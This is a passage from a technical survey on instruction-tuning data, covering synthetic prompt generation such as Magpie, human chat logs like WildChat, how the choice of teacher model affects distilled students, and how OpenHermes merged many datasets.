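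Persona-based prompting uses only one side of this arrangement. The developer describes a person and asks the model for a prompt that this person might write. A description of a nurse who works nights might lead to a question about sleeping during the day, while a retired geologist might ask about an unusual rock. With a long list of descriptions, the model covers many more subjects than it would if given the same request repeatedly. The prompts are likely to match their personas too neatly, though. Real nurses also want help with cover letters and birthday poems, so a pool in which nearly every nurse asks about nursing would be easy to recognize as synthetic.

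### Magpie

Magpie grew out of the replies to empty messages in WildChat, which Bill Yuchen Lin was the first to notice, according to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*. In these conversations, the chat template had nothing between the markers around the user's message before it opened the assistant's turn, so the model guessed at what was missing.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) gave Llama 3's chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and a user's message normally follows that marker, so the model wrote one, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" When it produced an end marker, the software opened the assistant's turn and the same model answered. The method needs no seed tasks or written request, but the developer must control the raw template, which is possible with open-weight models.

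It is surprising that this works, because the usual training loss excludes prompt tokens. Xu and colleagues report good prompts even from models trained that way. They suspect that these models retain some memory of their training prompts, but have not settled the question.

Magpie's prompts cost almost nothing to generate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took about an hour and a half on four GPUs to write 3 million of them, and 50 hours to answer them. Prompts and answers together cost about 12 cents per thousand examples, or $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Developers now use Magpie on a far larger scale. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes using it to generate about 163 billion tokens to pre-train a code model.

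Without steering, Magpie produces too many requests for information. They made up more than half of the prompts from the larger Llama, and few prompts called for mathematics or reasoning. A Llama-3-8B base model trained on 300,000 selected Magpie examples scored 47.9 on GSM8K, compared with 67.0 for one trained on OpenHermes 2.5. Models trained on WildChat and ShareGPT both scored just under 49, so this weakness isn't unique to synthetic prompts.

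A developer can correct the balance by placing a system message before the opening marker. If the message describes an assistant that helps with math problems, the model writes math questions. Xu and colleagues generated 150,000 prompts on math, code and reasoning this way, and adding them raised the GSM8K score to 63.1. A general system message about a helpful assistant, however, made the prompts easier and less clear.

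The Magpie paper also compares its method with Self-Instruct, using the smaller Llama to write 100,000 examples with each. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, the model trained on Magpie's data scored 20.2%, compared with 7.2% for the one trained on Self-Instruct's. The paper reports that most of the Self-Instruct prompts followed patterns in the seeds. The responses may also account for part of the gap, because Self-Instruct has the model continue a list of examples, while Magpie has it reply as a chatbot.

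### The coverage test and WildLlama

None of this settles whether a model learns as much from synthetic prompts as from human ones. Zhao and colleagues ran two experiments with WildChat that may seem relevant.

One test in the WildChat paper trained Llama-2 7B on the opening prompts of one dataset, then measured how well it predicted the opening prompts of another. The measure was the negative log-probability used in ordinary training, computed on prompts instead of responses. If a model trained on one dataset predicts another's prompts well, the first dataset probably contains similar material. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and OpenAssistant better than any model except those trained on these datasets. It also came close to the best result on Alpaca and Dolly.

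This is decent evidence that WildChat covers a wide range of prompts. But the experiment left out the responses, and a model can learn to predict questions without learning to answer them. Dataset size also affects the comparison. Each model trained on 70% of its dataset, so the WildChat model saw far more prompts than the Dolly model, whose full dataset has only 15,000.

Zhao and colleagues also mapped the prompts with t-SNE, which places similar texts near each other on a flat plot, and found that WildChat overlapped with the other datasets and extended beyond them. Xu and colleagues drew a map of this kind on which Magpie surrounds Alpaca, UltraChat and the Evol-Instruct data, and the one in *WizardLM* shows the evolved prompts more spread out than ShareGPT's. These maps are weak evidence, because each was made by researchers introducing a new dataset, and each showed that dataset as the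 most varied.

For the other experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on the WildChat conversations they had collected by mid-July 2023 and called the result WildLlama. They used Vicuna's training settings to make the comparison fair.

| Model | MT-Bench, first turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildLlama | 6.80 | 5.90 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 6.41 | 6.12 | 6.26 |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.68 | 5.57 | 6.13 |

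Vicuna's prompts came from ChatGPT users too, so this row compares two human collections and doesn't test synthetic prompts. The responses and the number and length of the conversations also differ. Meta trained Llama-2 Chat on private data and then improved it using people's preferences between answers, so its score depends on much more than its prompts. The lead over it is only 0.09 points on a test of 80 conversations, which may be chance.

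### Holding the teacher model fixed

A fair comparison of Magpie and human prompts requires the same teacher model to answer both. Without this control, Magpie seems to win easily. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on several pools and found that it scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with 300,000 selected Magpie examples from the smaller Llama, compared with 14.6% with more than twice as many examples from WildChat.

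But Llama 3 had answered Magpie's prompts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had answered WildChat's. Xu and colleagues then kept the Magpie prompts and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 15.0%. They concluded that Magpie depends little on which model writes the responses, since the result still beat every other pool. That is hard to accept on AlpacaEval 2, where the change removed nearly all of Magpie's lead over WildChat. Their conclusion fits better with Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult user questions, where the score fell only from 14.9% to 13.7%, still well above WildChat's 8.7%.

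Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, ran a better-controlled test. They took the opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, which left about 454,000 prompts. They then replaced the original responses with new ones from two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B, much as Zheng and colleagues had suggested when they released the logs. Magpie datasets from the same two models already existed, so Ma and colleagues could train Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of examples from the same teacher. The main difference was whether people or the teacher model had written the prompts.

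| Teacher model | Examples in each set | MT-Bench, Magpie prompts | MT-Bench, human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Repeated sampling from the same model typically changed these scores by about 0.1, so gaps of 0.6 and 0.7 are unlikely to be due to chance. In a third comparison, with 300,000 examples in each set, the human prompts led by only 0.14, even though their teacher model was a larger Llama than the 70-billion-parameter one used for Magpie's set.

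Two features of the design favored the human prompts. First, to match the size of Magpie's sets, Ma and colleagues had a model grade the responses and kept the examples with the best grades, about one in nine for the smaller set. The Gemma version of Magpie had been filtered similarly, but probably not as strictly in every case. Second, LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MT-Bench, the test they used, and filtering out toxic conversations and duplicates would not have removed them. MT-Bench is small enough that a few leaked questions could affect the results.

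The results also varied between base models. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.10 when trained on Ma and colleagues' full set of human prompts with Llama-3.1-405B's responses, against 5.61 with the strongest Magpie set. OLMo-2-13B did better with that Magpie set, scoring 6.85 against 6.49. Only the Magpie set included second turns, and OLMo's deficit with the human prompts came entirely from the second turn. On first turns, it scored 7.50 with the human prompts and 7.16 with Magpie. All of these comparisons used different teacher models for the two sets.

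The choice of responses mattered far more than the source of the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 when trained on the original LMSYS responses that a model had picked as the best for each prompt, and 6.82 when trained on new responses to the same prompts.

Other synthetic prompts may do better than Magpie's. The WizardLM paper compares a model trained on 70,000 evolved prompts with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. ChatGPT wrote the responses in both datasets. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the one trained on evolved prompts, by 12.4 points on the paper's own test and 3.8 points on Vicuna's. GPT-4 rated the two models about equal on Vicuna's test. Much of the advantage therefore appears on tests with complicated requests, and a developer whose users mostly ask simple questions might gain very little from evolved prompts.

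### Whether untidy prompts do harm

People misspell words, leave some out and send half-finished sentences, which might be a reason to prefer synthetic prompts. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested the effect of such errors by deliberately damaging clean data. They combined GPT4-Alpaca, Dolly and part of Super-NaturalInstructions into a set of 122,806 examples and altered the instructions in six ways. One was to delete common words, so that "Translate the sentence into French" became "Translate sentence French." The others were to shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell about a quarter of the words. They then trained four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, on versions with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged.

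Training on damaged instructions did little harm. When every training instruction was damaged, scores on undamaged GSM8K questions changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points compared with clean training. The largest Llama rose from 78.1 to 78.6 on MMLU. The smaller one rose from 63.0 to 66.2 on BBH, but this looks like chance, because its scores at 25%, 50% and 75% damage were 66.0, 62.7 and 62.9. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words in every GPT4-Alpaca instruction, and the smaller Llama did no worse on BBH or GSM8K than when trained on the originals.

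Training on damaged data sometimes helped when the test instructions were also damaged. When every MMLU instruction was damaged, the largest Llama scored 72.8 after training on fully damaged data and 71.4 after training on clean data. The GSM8K results for damaged tests are difficult to use. The smaller Qwen model scored about 13 when a quarter of the questions were damaged and 45 when all of them were. It got about 80% of undamaged questions right, so a score of 13 could not be ordinary accuracy with three quarters of the questions intact.

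Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from relying on particular wordings. They also note that the model may infer the task from the rest of the prompt, since they damaged only the instruction and left any accompanying passage intact. When a paragraph is followed by a shorter version of it, the model hardly needs the word "summarize." This agrees with the finding from the first section that models can learn to follow instructions from responses alone.

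Typing errors therefore seem a poor reason to throw out human prompts. The study has less bearing on the ambiguous requests and mid-conversation topic changes that WildChat also contains, because randomly deleting words doesn't imitate them. Alajrami and colleagues also kept the responses written for the clean instructions, whereas in a chat log the model had to answer the untidy message, and any misunderstanding became part of the training data.

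### The best case for each

Human prompts are most useful for finding out what people want. A developer who writes seed tasks, personas or system messages can ask only for kinds of prompt that someone has already thought of. Magpie doesn't have this limit, but its prompts depend on what its model learned from earlier training data, and new users don't influence them. Few dataset designers would have planned for a half-translated email or a program pasted in with a vague complaint, but an assistant will receive both. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this variety has some value even when the same model answers all the prompts.

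Synthetic prompts make more sense when developers already know what their data is missing. Magpie can generate 150,000 math and coding questions on request, while finding that many usable ones in a chat log would require a very large log. Synthetic prompts also avoid publishing people's private messages without their consent, though a model can still repeat personal details it memorized. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data. That makes the data cleaner than WildChat, but it also gives models fewer examples of how to handle harmful requests.

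Ma and colleagues found that translation can be an alternative to synthetic prompts for languages with few public chat logs. They machine-translated their English prompts into Japanese and had Gemma-2-27B answer them. All five base models they tested scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench when trained on this data than when trained on a Japanese Self-Instruct dataset from GPT-4. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 5.64 instead of 3.85. The translated set was more than eight times as large and had a different teacher, so the prompts alone may not explain the gain. Translated prompts also reflect the interests of English-speaking users, few of whom would have asked about Japanese tax forms or school entrance exams.

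## Choosing the model that writes the responses

The training loss is usually computed only on the response, so the model that writes the responses strongly influences what the new model learns to produce. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, changing the responses had a far larger effect than changing the source of the prompts.

The model in training, often called the student, learns whatever patterns recur in its teacher model's responses, including their layout, length, way of reasoning and mistakes. The loss is computed the same way for right and wrong answers.

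### The same prompts with 54 teachers

Feuer and Hegde (2025) built the *WILDCHAT-50M* dataset to compare teacher models. They took the prompts from the first WildChat release and had open-weight models of 0.5 to 104 billion parameters answer them, each in more than a million conversations. Their study covers 54 models, 35 of which are variants that share a base model with another. The work took about two months and 10,000 hours of GPU time. Users had written their follow-up messages in reply to ChatGPT, so some of those messages probably make little sense after another model's answer.

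For the main comparison, they trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers. In the table below, sizes are in billions of parameters and scores are in percent, except for MT-Bench. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Teacher | Size | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 6.86 | 41.0 | 37 | 48 | 30 |
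| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 6.23 | 24.9 | 34 | 47 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 6.26 | 21.1 | 38 | 46 | 33 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52 | 6.05 | 25.1 | 26 | 47 | 29 |
| Command R+ | 104 | 6.05 | 13.4 | 28 | 49 | 32 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 6.03 | 17.3 | 29 | 49 | 30 |

The AlpacaEval 2 score was three times as high with the best teacher as with the worst. IFEval scores varied by 12 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 4. Reasoning and knowledge hardly changed, with a range of 3 points on BBH and 4 on MMLU-Pro. A developer who cares mainly about those abilities would have gained little from switching teachers on these prompts.

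### What made a good teacher

A teacher model's size was a poor guide to how well the model trained on its responses would perform. Command R+ was the largest teacher but led to the worst AlpacaEval 2 score, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one on most tests.

A teacher's own test scores were no better at predicting how well its student would score. Feuer and Hegde compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.3-70B on six benchmarks, then compared the students trained on their responses on the same six. The better teacher had the better student on only three of them, as expected by chance, though six benchmarks are too few to be conclusive. The two teachers were nearly tied on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but Qwen's student scored 41.0 there and Llama's scored 24.9.

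Longer responses don't seem to explain Qwen's advantage either. When Feuer and Hegde shortened Qwen's responses to at most the length of Llama's, the student's average over nine benchmarks went from 0.400 to 0.404.

Students reliably picked up their teacher's style. The researchers counted formatting in the answers to 80 MT-Bench turns, this time with students trained on 500,000 conversations. Qwen used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Qwen used 135 third-level headings and its student 149, while Llama used 22 and its student 32.

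Accuracy passed from teacher to student less reliably. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in these tests, tended to describe the answers of Qwen's student as comprehensive and detailed, and scored them higher than those of Llama's student. In five of the 80 turns, Llama beat Qwen's student even though Llama's student had lost to it. In four of those five, the judge gave factual errors as a main reason for the low score of Llama's student, which had learned to lay out its answers like Llama's but not to make them as accurate. Five turns are thin evidence, but they are consistent with the flat MMLU-Pro scores.

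Teachers from the student's own model family had some advantage. The Qwen2-7B base model averaged 0.43 when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, 0.42 with Qwen2.5-72B's and 0.39 with Llama-3.1-8B's. For the Llama base model, scores with the small Llama and small Qwen teachers differed by only 0.01.

Mixing two teachers' responses brought no benefit, since each blend scored between its two sources or level with one of them. Feuer and Hegde conclude that a developer should find one good teacher and use it throughout. They also found that different models' responses to the same prompt share many words. They consider this overlap unusually high, but they had no human responses for comparison.

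### Re-Wild

Feuer and Hegde built their mixture, Re-Wild, around Qwen2.5-72B's responses. It combines 246,750 WildChat conversations with responses from Qwen, 99,800 multiple-choice questions from a training set that accompanies MMLU, and 20,000 algebra problems from Tülu 3. At 366,550 examples, Re-Wild is about 40% of the size of the Tülu 3 mixture, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on average across nine benchmarks when trained on Re-Wild than on Tülu 3. The lead came mainly from chat and instruction following.

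This is good evidence that, on tests of chat, a well-chosen teacher can make up for a smaller dataset. It doesn't show that the teacher alone caused the win, because the two mixtures also used different prompts. The multiple-choice questions may have helped on MMLU-Pro, which has the same format. Feuer and Hegde also left coding out of their tests, although coding is one of the skills Tülu 3 was built to teach.

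More data kept helping when the teacher model was good. For most teachers, average scores rose steadily as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations. With the original ChatGPT responses, most of them from GPT-3.5, the gains tapered off much sooner.

### The dispute over imitation

Researchers were already debating in 2023 whether student models learn anything beyond style. After Alpaca and Vicuna, many people believed that small open models could nearly match ChatGPT by training on its output. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations.

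In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Automatic tests were much less favorable. Scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, fell after training.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

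ChatGPT scored 31. The last row shows that imitation worked reasonably well when the data focused on the task.

The crowd workers were so impressed because the students had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method with ChatGPT's usual overview, list and summary, but got the content completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. They also repeated other researchers' warning that teaching a model to state facts it hasn't learned may train it to guess.

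Microsoft's Orca appeared within weeks, with more encouraging results. Its developers thought that earlier student models had copied style because the short answers they were trained on contained little else. They added system messages asking the teacher for step-by-step explanations, then trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BBH and roughly matched ChatGPT's, but remained well behind GPT-4. The prompts came from the FLAN collection of academic tasks, so the gains were again on the kinds of tasks the training data covered.

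Results from later student models rule out the strong form of the 2023 conclusion. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million reasoning traces, which raised its average over twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest they had kept out of their design experiments, rose from 8.0 to 53.3. Contest answers are either right or wrong, so a confident tone can't explain the gain.

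Even at 1,000 tokens per trace, the new data would contain eight times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023, and real traces are often much longer. The starting model was also far better than LLaMA, as they had recommended, and the data concentrated on mathematics, code and science. Their finding about facts has held up better. The same student's score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires specialist knowledge. Imitation can teach a capable model to work through problems, but it seems a poor way to teach it facts it doesn't know.

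### Whether a stronger model is a better teacher

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 open-weight models as teachers, the models that write the training responses. Each teacher answered the same 100,000 Magpie prompts. The researchers then trained five base models of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of responses and averaged the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Larger teachers often did no better than smaller ones from the same family, a result the paper calls the Larger Models' Paradox.

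Gemma 2 is a stronger example of the paradox than Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405-billion-parameter version as a teacher for four of the five students, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. When Xu and colleagues repeated one training run with four random samples of the prompts, the scores ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so leads this small could be chance. Still, using a teacher nearly six times as large seems to have brought little or no benefit. With Gemma 2, the 9-billion-parameter version beat the 27-billion-parameter one by 1.4 to 1.7 points for three students, though the larger version was slightly ahead in a further test with a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B.

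In a separate comparison with mixed prompts, a student trained on GPT-4's responses scored only 5.7, compared with 14.9 for one trained on Gemma-2-9B's and 16.2 for one trained on Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges marked GPT-4's answers down for being shorter, in which case the low score would reflect the test more than GPT-4's ability as a teacher.

They explain the paradox by compatibility, and compare a large teacher's responses to a college textbook in a primary school. To measure this, they calculate the student's average loss on a teacher's responses before any training. They then combine it with the average score from a reward model, which is a model trained to grade responses:

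$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here r is the average grade, L is the average loss, and β, set to 3, controls how heavily the loss counts. A teacher gets a high value if its responses get high grades and the student's loss on them is fairly low.

The formula ranked teachers in nearly the same order as their students' results, with an average rank correlation of 0.889 (1 is a perfect match). But the reward model's grades alone reached 0.871, so the compatibility term added very little. The results for Gemma-2-2B are better evidence that compatibility matters. It scored 12.9 with its best teacher, its own instruction-tuned version, and 11.7 with Qwen2.5-72B.

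### Long reasoning traces

The choice of teacher may matter more for reasoning traces, since the student has to imitate thousands of tokens of reasoning as well as an answer. Guha and colleagues compared teachers as the last step in building OpenThoughts3, a pool of 850,000 math, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. In each of more than 1,000 experiments on the pool's design, they changed a single step, generated 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged its scores on eight tests.

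Some results from the earlier steps were surprising. Neither human nor synthetic questions were consistently better. Code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the best sixteen. Taking 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions with one answer each. Checking the answers didn't help. In math, the student scored 40.0 when trained on answers GPT had verified and 41.6 when trained on a random subset of the same size. Perhaps a trace with a wrong final answer still contains mostly sound steps.

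In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was the best teacher. Models trained on its responses to math questions averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. For code questions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0. The standard errors were around half a point. DeepSeek-R1 was a worse teacher than QwQ-32B even though it has about twenty times as many parameters and scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 23 points higher on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

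*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) had found the opposite a few months earlier, with R1's traces outperforming QwQ's. QwQ had a preview version and a later final one, which may explain some of the conflict. The choice of student model may explain more of it, because the same paper found that Qwen students learned better from QwQ's traces than Llama students did.

A much broader comparison supports this second explanation. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 math problems, then trained five base models, the students, on each teacher's traces. They generated each set of traces three times and averaged the results. The table shows six of the teachers and three of the students, with sizes in billions of parameters and average scores on four math tests.

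| Teacher | Size | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 | 92.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

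As a teacher, QwQ beat R1 by almost 5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B but lost to it by 1 point for Llama. The 4-billion-parameter teacher was close to the best for all three students, including one more than three times its size. GPT-OSS-120B did well on the test problems itself, but students trained on its responses did poorly. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' results averaged only 0.23, and a teacher's size had almost no correlation with those results.

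*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) suggests why a model that solves problems well can be a poor teacher. During training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it has only its own steps to build on. If their styles differ, small departures from the teacher's style add up over a long solution until the student is working from a partial solution unlike any in its training data.

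This suggests choosing traces that the student already finds likely, but Yang and colleagues found that such traces can be too familiar to teach it much. They looked for tokens that the student considers improbable but still ranks near the top of its options. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

where p_k is the student's probability for the k-th token of the trace before training, and rank_k is 1 for its most likely token, 2 for the next, and so on. Low values are better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1 would have a ratio of 9.5 by itself, because there is little to learn from it. One with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 80 would have a ratio of 11.6, because it is too foreign. A token with a probability of 0.1 and a rank of 3 comes out at 1.3.

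The measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, the denominator alone. It also worked with only 200 traces per teacher. When it was used this way to choose among six teachers, the students averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible choices and 45.7 for always choosing the largest teacher. The correlation depends on the cap on the rank, though, and fell to 0.70 when the cap was 50 instead of 100. Yang and colleagues also tested the measure only on traces for math problems.

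*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes a faster test that doesn't require full traces. Each candidate teacher rewords the same sample of problems, and the developer picks the teacher whose wording gives the untrained student the lowest loss. The test worked in the paper's own experiments, but it relies only on how familiar the text is to the student, and Yang and colleagues found familiarity a weak guide when they measured it on whole traces.

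A student model's size can also limit how much it learns from a strong teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They learned better from a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from large and small teachers.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran those experiments and added each student's score before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse. The students were already instruction-tuned and good at math, so the comparison had mostly measured which teacher harmed them least. The original data also included only problems that both teachers had solved, which left out harder problems that only the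 stronger teacher had solved.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct answer from each teacher. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of this benefit came from having more correct examples, not from better reasoning in each one. The task tests were small and most results came from a single run, but repeating four tasks with three seeds didn't change the conclusions. The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because most of their teachers could already solve the problems well. A teacher has to be good enough to answer the prompts, but beyond that, its fit with the student can matter more than further strength.

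Developers can also choose among several responses from one teacher. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found that training on the response the teacher gave the highest probability worked better than training on a random one. Choosing by the student's probabilities added another 1.05 to 1.23 points on a math test, but the student had to score every candidate first.

### Running a small comparison

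A developer can compare a few teachers before paying for a full dataset. The prompts should be a random sample from the planned dataset, and every teacher should answer all of them with the same system message. A sample of about 30,000 was enough for Guha and colleagues to detect differences of 2 points. Everything else about training should stay the same. The results should include the student's score before training, because Kajitsuka and colleagues found that even the best teacher in a comparison can make a student worse.

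When each teacher supplies the same number of examples, a wordy teacher still supplies more training tokens. To correct for this, the developer can shuffle the prompts once and add each teacher's responses in that order until every teacher's set reaches the same token total. The wordier teacher will then cover fewer prompts, so it makes sense to compare teachers both with equal examples and with equal tokens. If a teacher wins only with equal examples, its lead may come from the length of its responses. The developer also needs a fixed rule for responses that hit the length limit, because a trace that stops before the answer doesn't teach the student to finish.

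Each teacher needs at least three runs, with newly sampled responses and a new training seed each time. Scores across the four prompt samples that Xu and colleagues tried had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. At that level of noise, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.3, so a lead of half a point could easily be chance. Some tests should have answers that a program can check, because a judge may reward formatting that the student copied from the teacher.

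Such a comparison is affordable for ordinary chat data. Feuer and Hegde trained on 250,000 conversations in about 5.5 hours on four H100 GPUs. If training time scales with the amount of data, comparing six teachers, with three runs each on 30,000 conversations, would take roughly 50 GPU-hours, plus the cost of generating responses and testing. Reasoning traces would cost several times more. When the leading teachers are too close to separate, the developer can choose the cheapest one whose terms allow training on its output.

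## Merging datasets into one pool: OpenHermes

A developer can combine other people's published datasets, as Teknium did with OpenHermes, instead of collecting prompts and paying for a teacher model to answer them. Merging takes little computation, but the developer has to decide how to fit together records from different projects, and those decisions affect the trained model.

### From 242,000 entries to a million

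The first version had 242,000 entries, and GPT-4 wrote most of them. Teknium named the sources in *OpenHermes-7B*, the model card (descriptive page) for a model trained on this version. The sources included Teknium's own GPTeacher collection of instructions, role-play and code, WizardLM's evolved prompts, CAMEL's question sets on specialist subjects, and several smaller synthetic datasets. An earlier model, Nous-Hermes, was trained on the same mix plus two private datasets.

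Leaving out the private data may have lowered OpenHermes's scores on some tests. Teknium's *OpenHermes 2*, a later model card, compares 13-billion-parameter versions of the two models. OpenHermes scored 4.4 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1.6 points lower on AGIEval, a set of questions from admissions and other exams. The models were level on two other groups of tests. The card doesn't report whether they shared the same filtering and training settings, so the private data may not explain the whole gap.

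OpenHermes 2 had 900,000 entries. The edit history of Teknium's *OpenHermes-2-Mistral-7B* (2023) dates its model card to mid-October 2023. OpenHermes 2.5, with a million entries, came out on October 29, according to Featherless' *OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* (2023). Both cards had the note "More details soon" where the first OpenHermes card had listed its sources. Willison reported that Teknium released the full data, a 2-gigabyte file, about three months later.

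### What the sources supplied

Shen, Cai and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5 to train a low-cost language model and listed the dataset's sources in *JetMoE* (2024). The list has 16 sources if the two Evol-Instruct sets count separately, which matches the number in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

| Material | Sources |
|---|---|
| Academic tasks with explanations | SlimOrca (550,000 entries) |
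| General synthetic instructions | Airoboros 2.2, GPTeacher, GPT4-LLM, CoT Alpaca, Unnatural Instructions |
| Prompts that a model made harder | Evol-Instruct 70K, Evol-Instruct 140K |
| Math and science | MetaMath (40,000 entries), CAMEL, Platypus |
| Code | Glaive Code Assistant |
| Chats with real users | ShareGPT, Chatbot Arena, Collective Cognition |
| Medicine | Medical Tasks |

More than half the entries in OpenHermes came from SlimOrca, an open imitation of Microsoft's Orca data that also took its prompts from the FLAN collection. The pool is therefore less varied than its 16 sources suggest.

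SlimOrca probably influenced training less than you would expect from its number of entries, because its responses are likely shorter than those in some other sources, and longer responses add more terms to the loss. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports average response lengths of 492 characters for OpenOrca, SlimOrca's parent dataset, and about 2,000 for Evol-Instruct and CAMEL's science sets. These averages are for the original collections, and Teknium's selections from them may differ.

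Teknium kept only the GPT-4 conversations from ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena. This fits Feuer and Hegde's later advice to use a single teacher, but not all of the pool's responses came from GPT-4. For example, ChatGPT wrote those in the original Evol-Instruct data.

OpenHermes improved one base model's math much more than WildChat did. Xia and colleagues trained two base models separately on all of OpenHermes 2.5 and on the English part of WildChat. Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 55.1 to 73.2 with OpenHermes, but only to 56.9 with WildChat. A likely reason is that OpenHermes includes MetaMath, which was made by rewriting training questions from GSM8K and another math dataset. Qwen2-7B started at 72.4 and reached about 80 with either pool, so the extra math data seems to have mattered less for a model that was already good at math.

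### Making the records fit together

The source datasets were in different formats. An Alpaca-style record has separate fields for an instruction, an optional input and an output, while a ShareGPT-style record has a list of messages, each labeled with its sender. Teknium converted everything to the ShareGPT format. For an Alpaca-style record, this normally means joining the instruction and input into a user message and making the output the assistant's reply.

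System messages require more care because those in Orca-style data often ask for a step-by-step explanation. Keeping them teaches the model to explain its steps on request, whereas dropping them teaches it to do so even when nobody asks. The converted records look equally tidy either way, so other developers need to know whether the converter kept the system messages.

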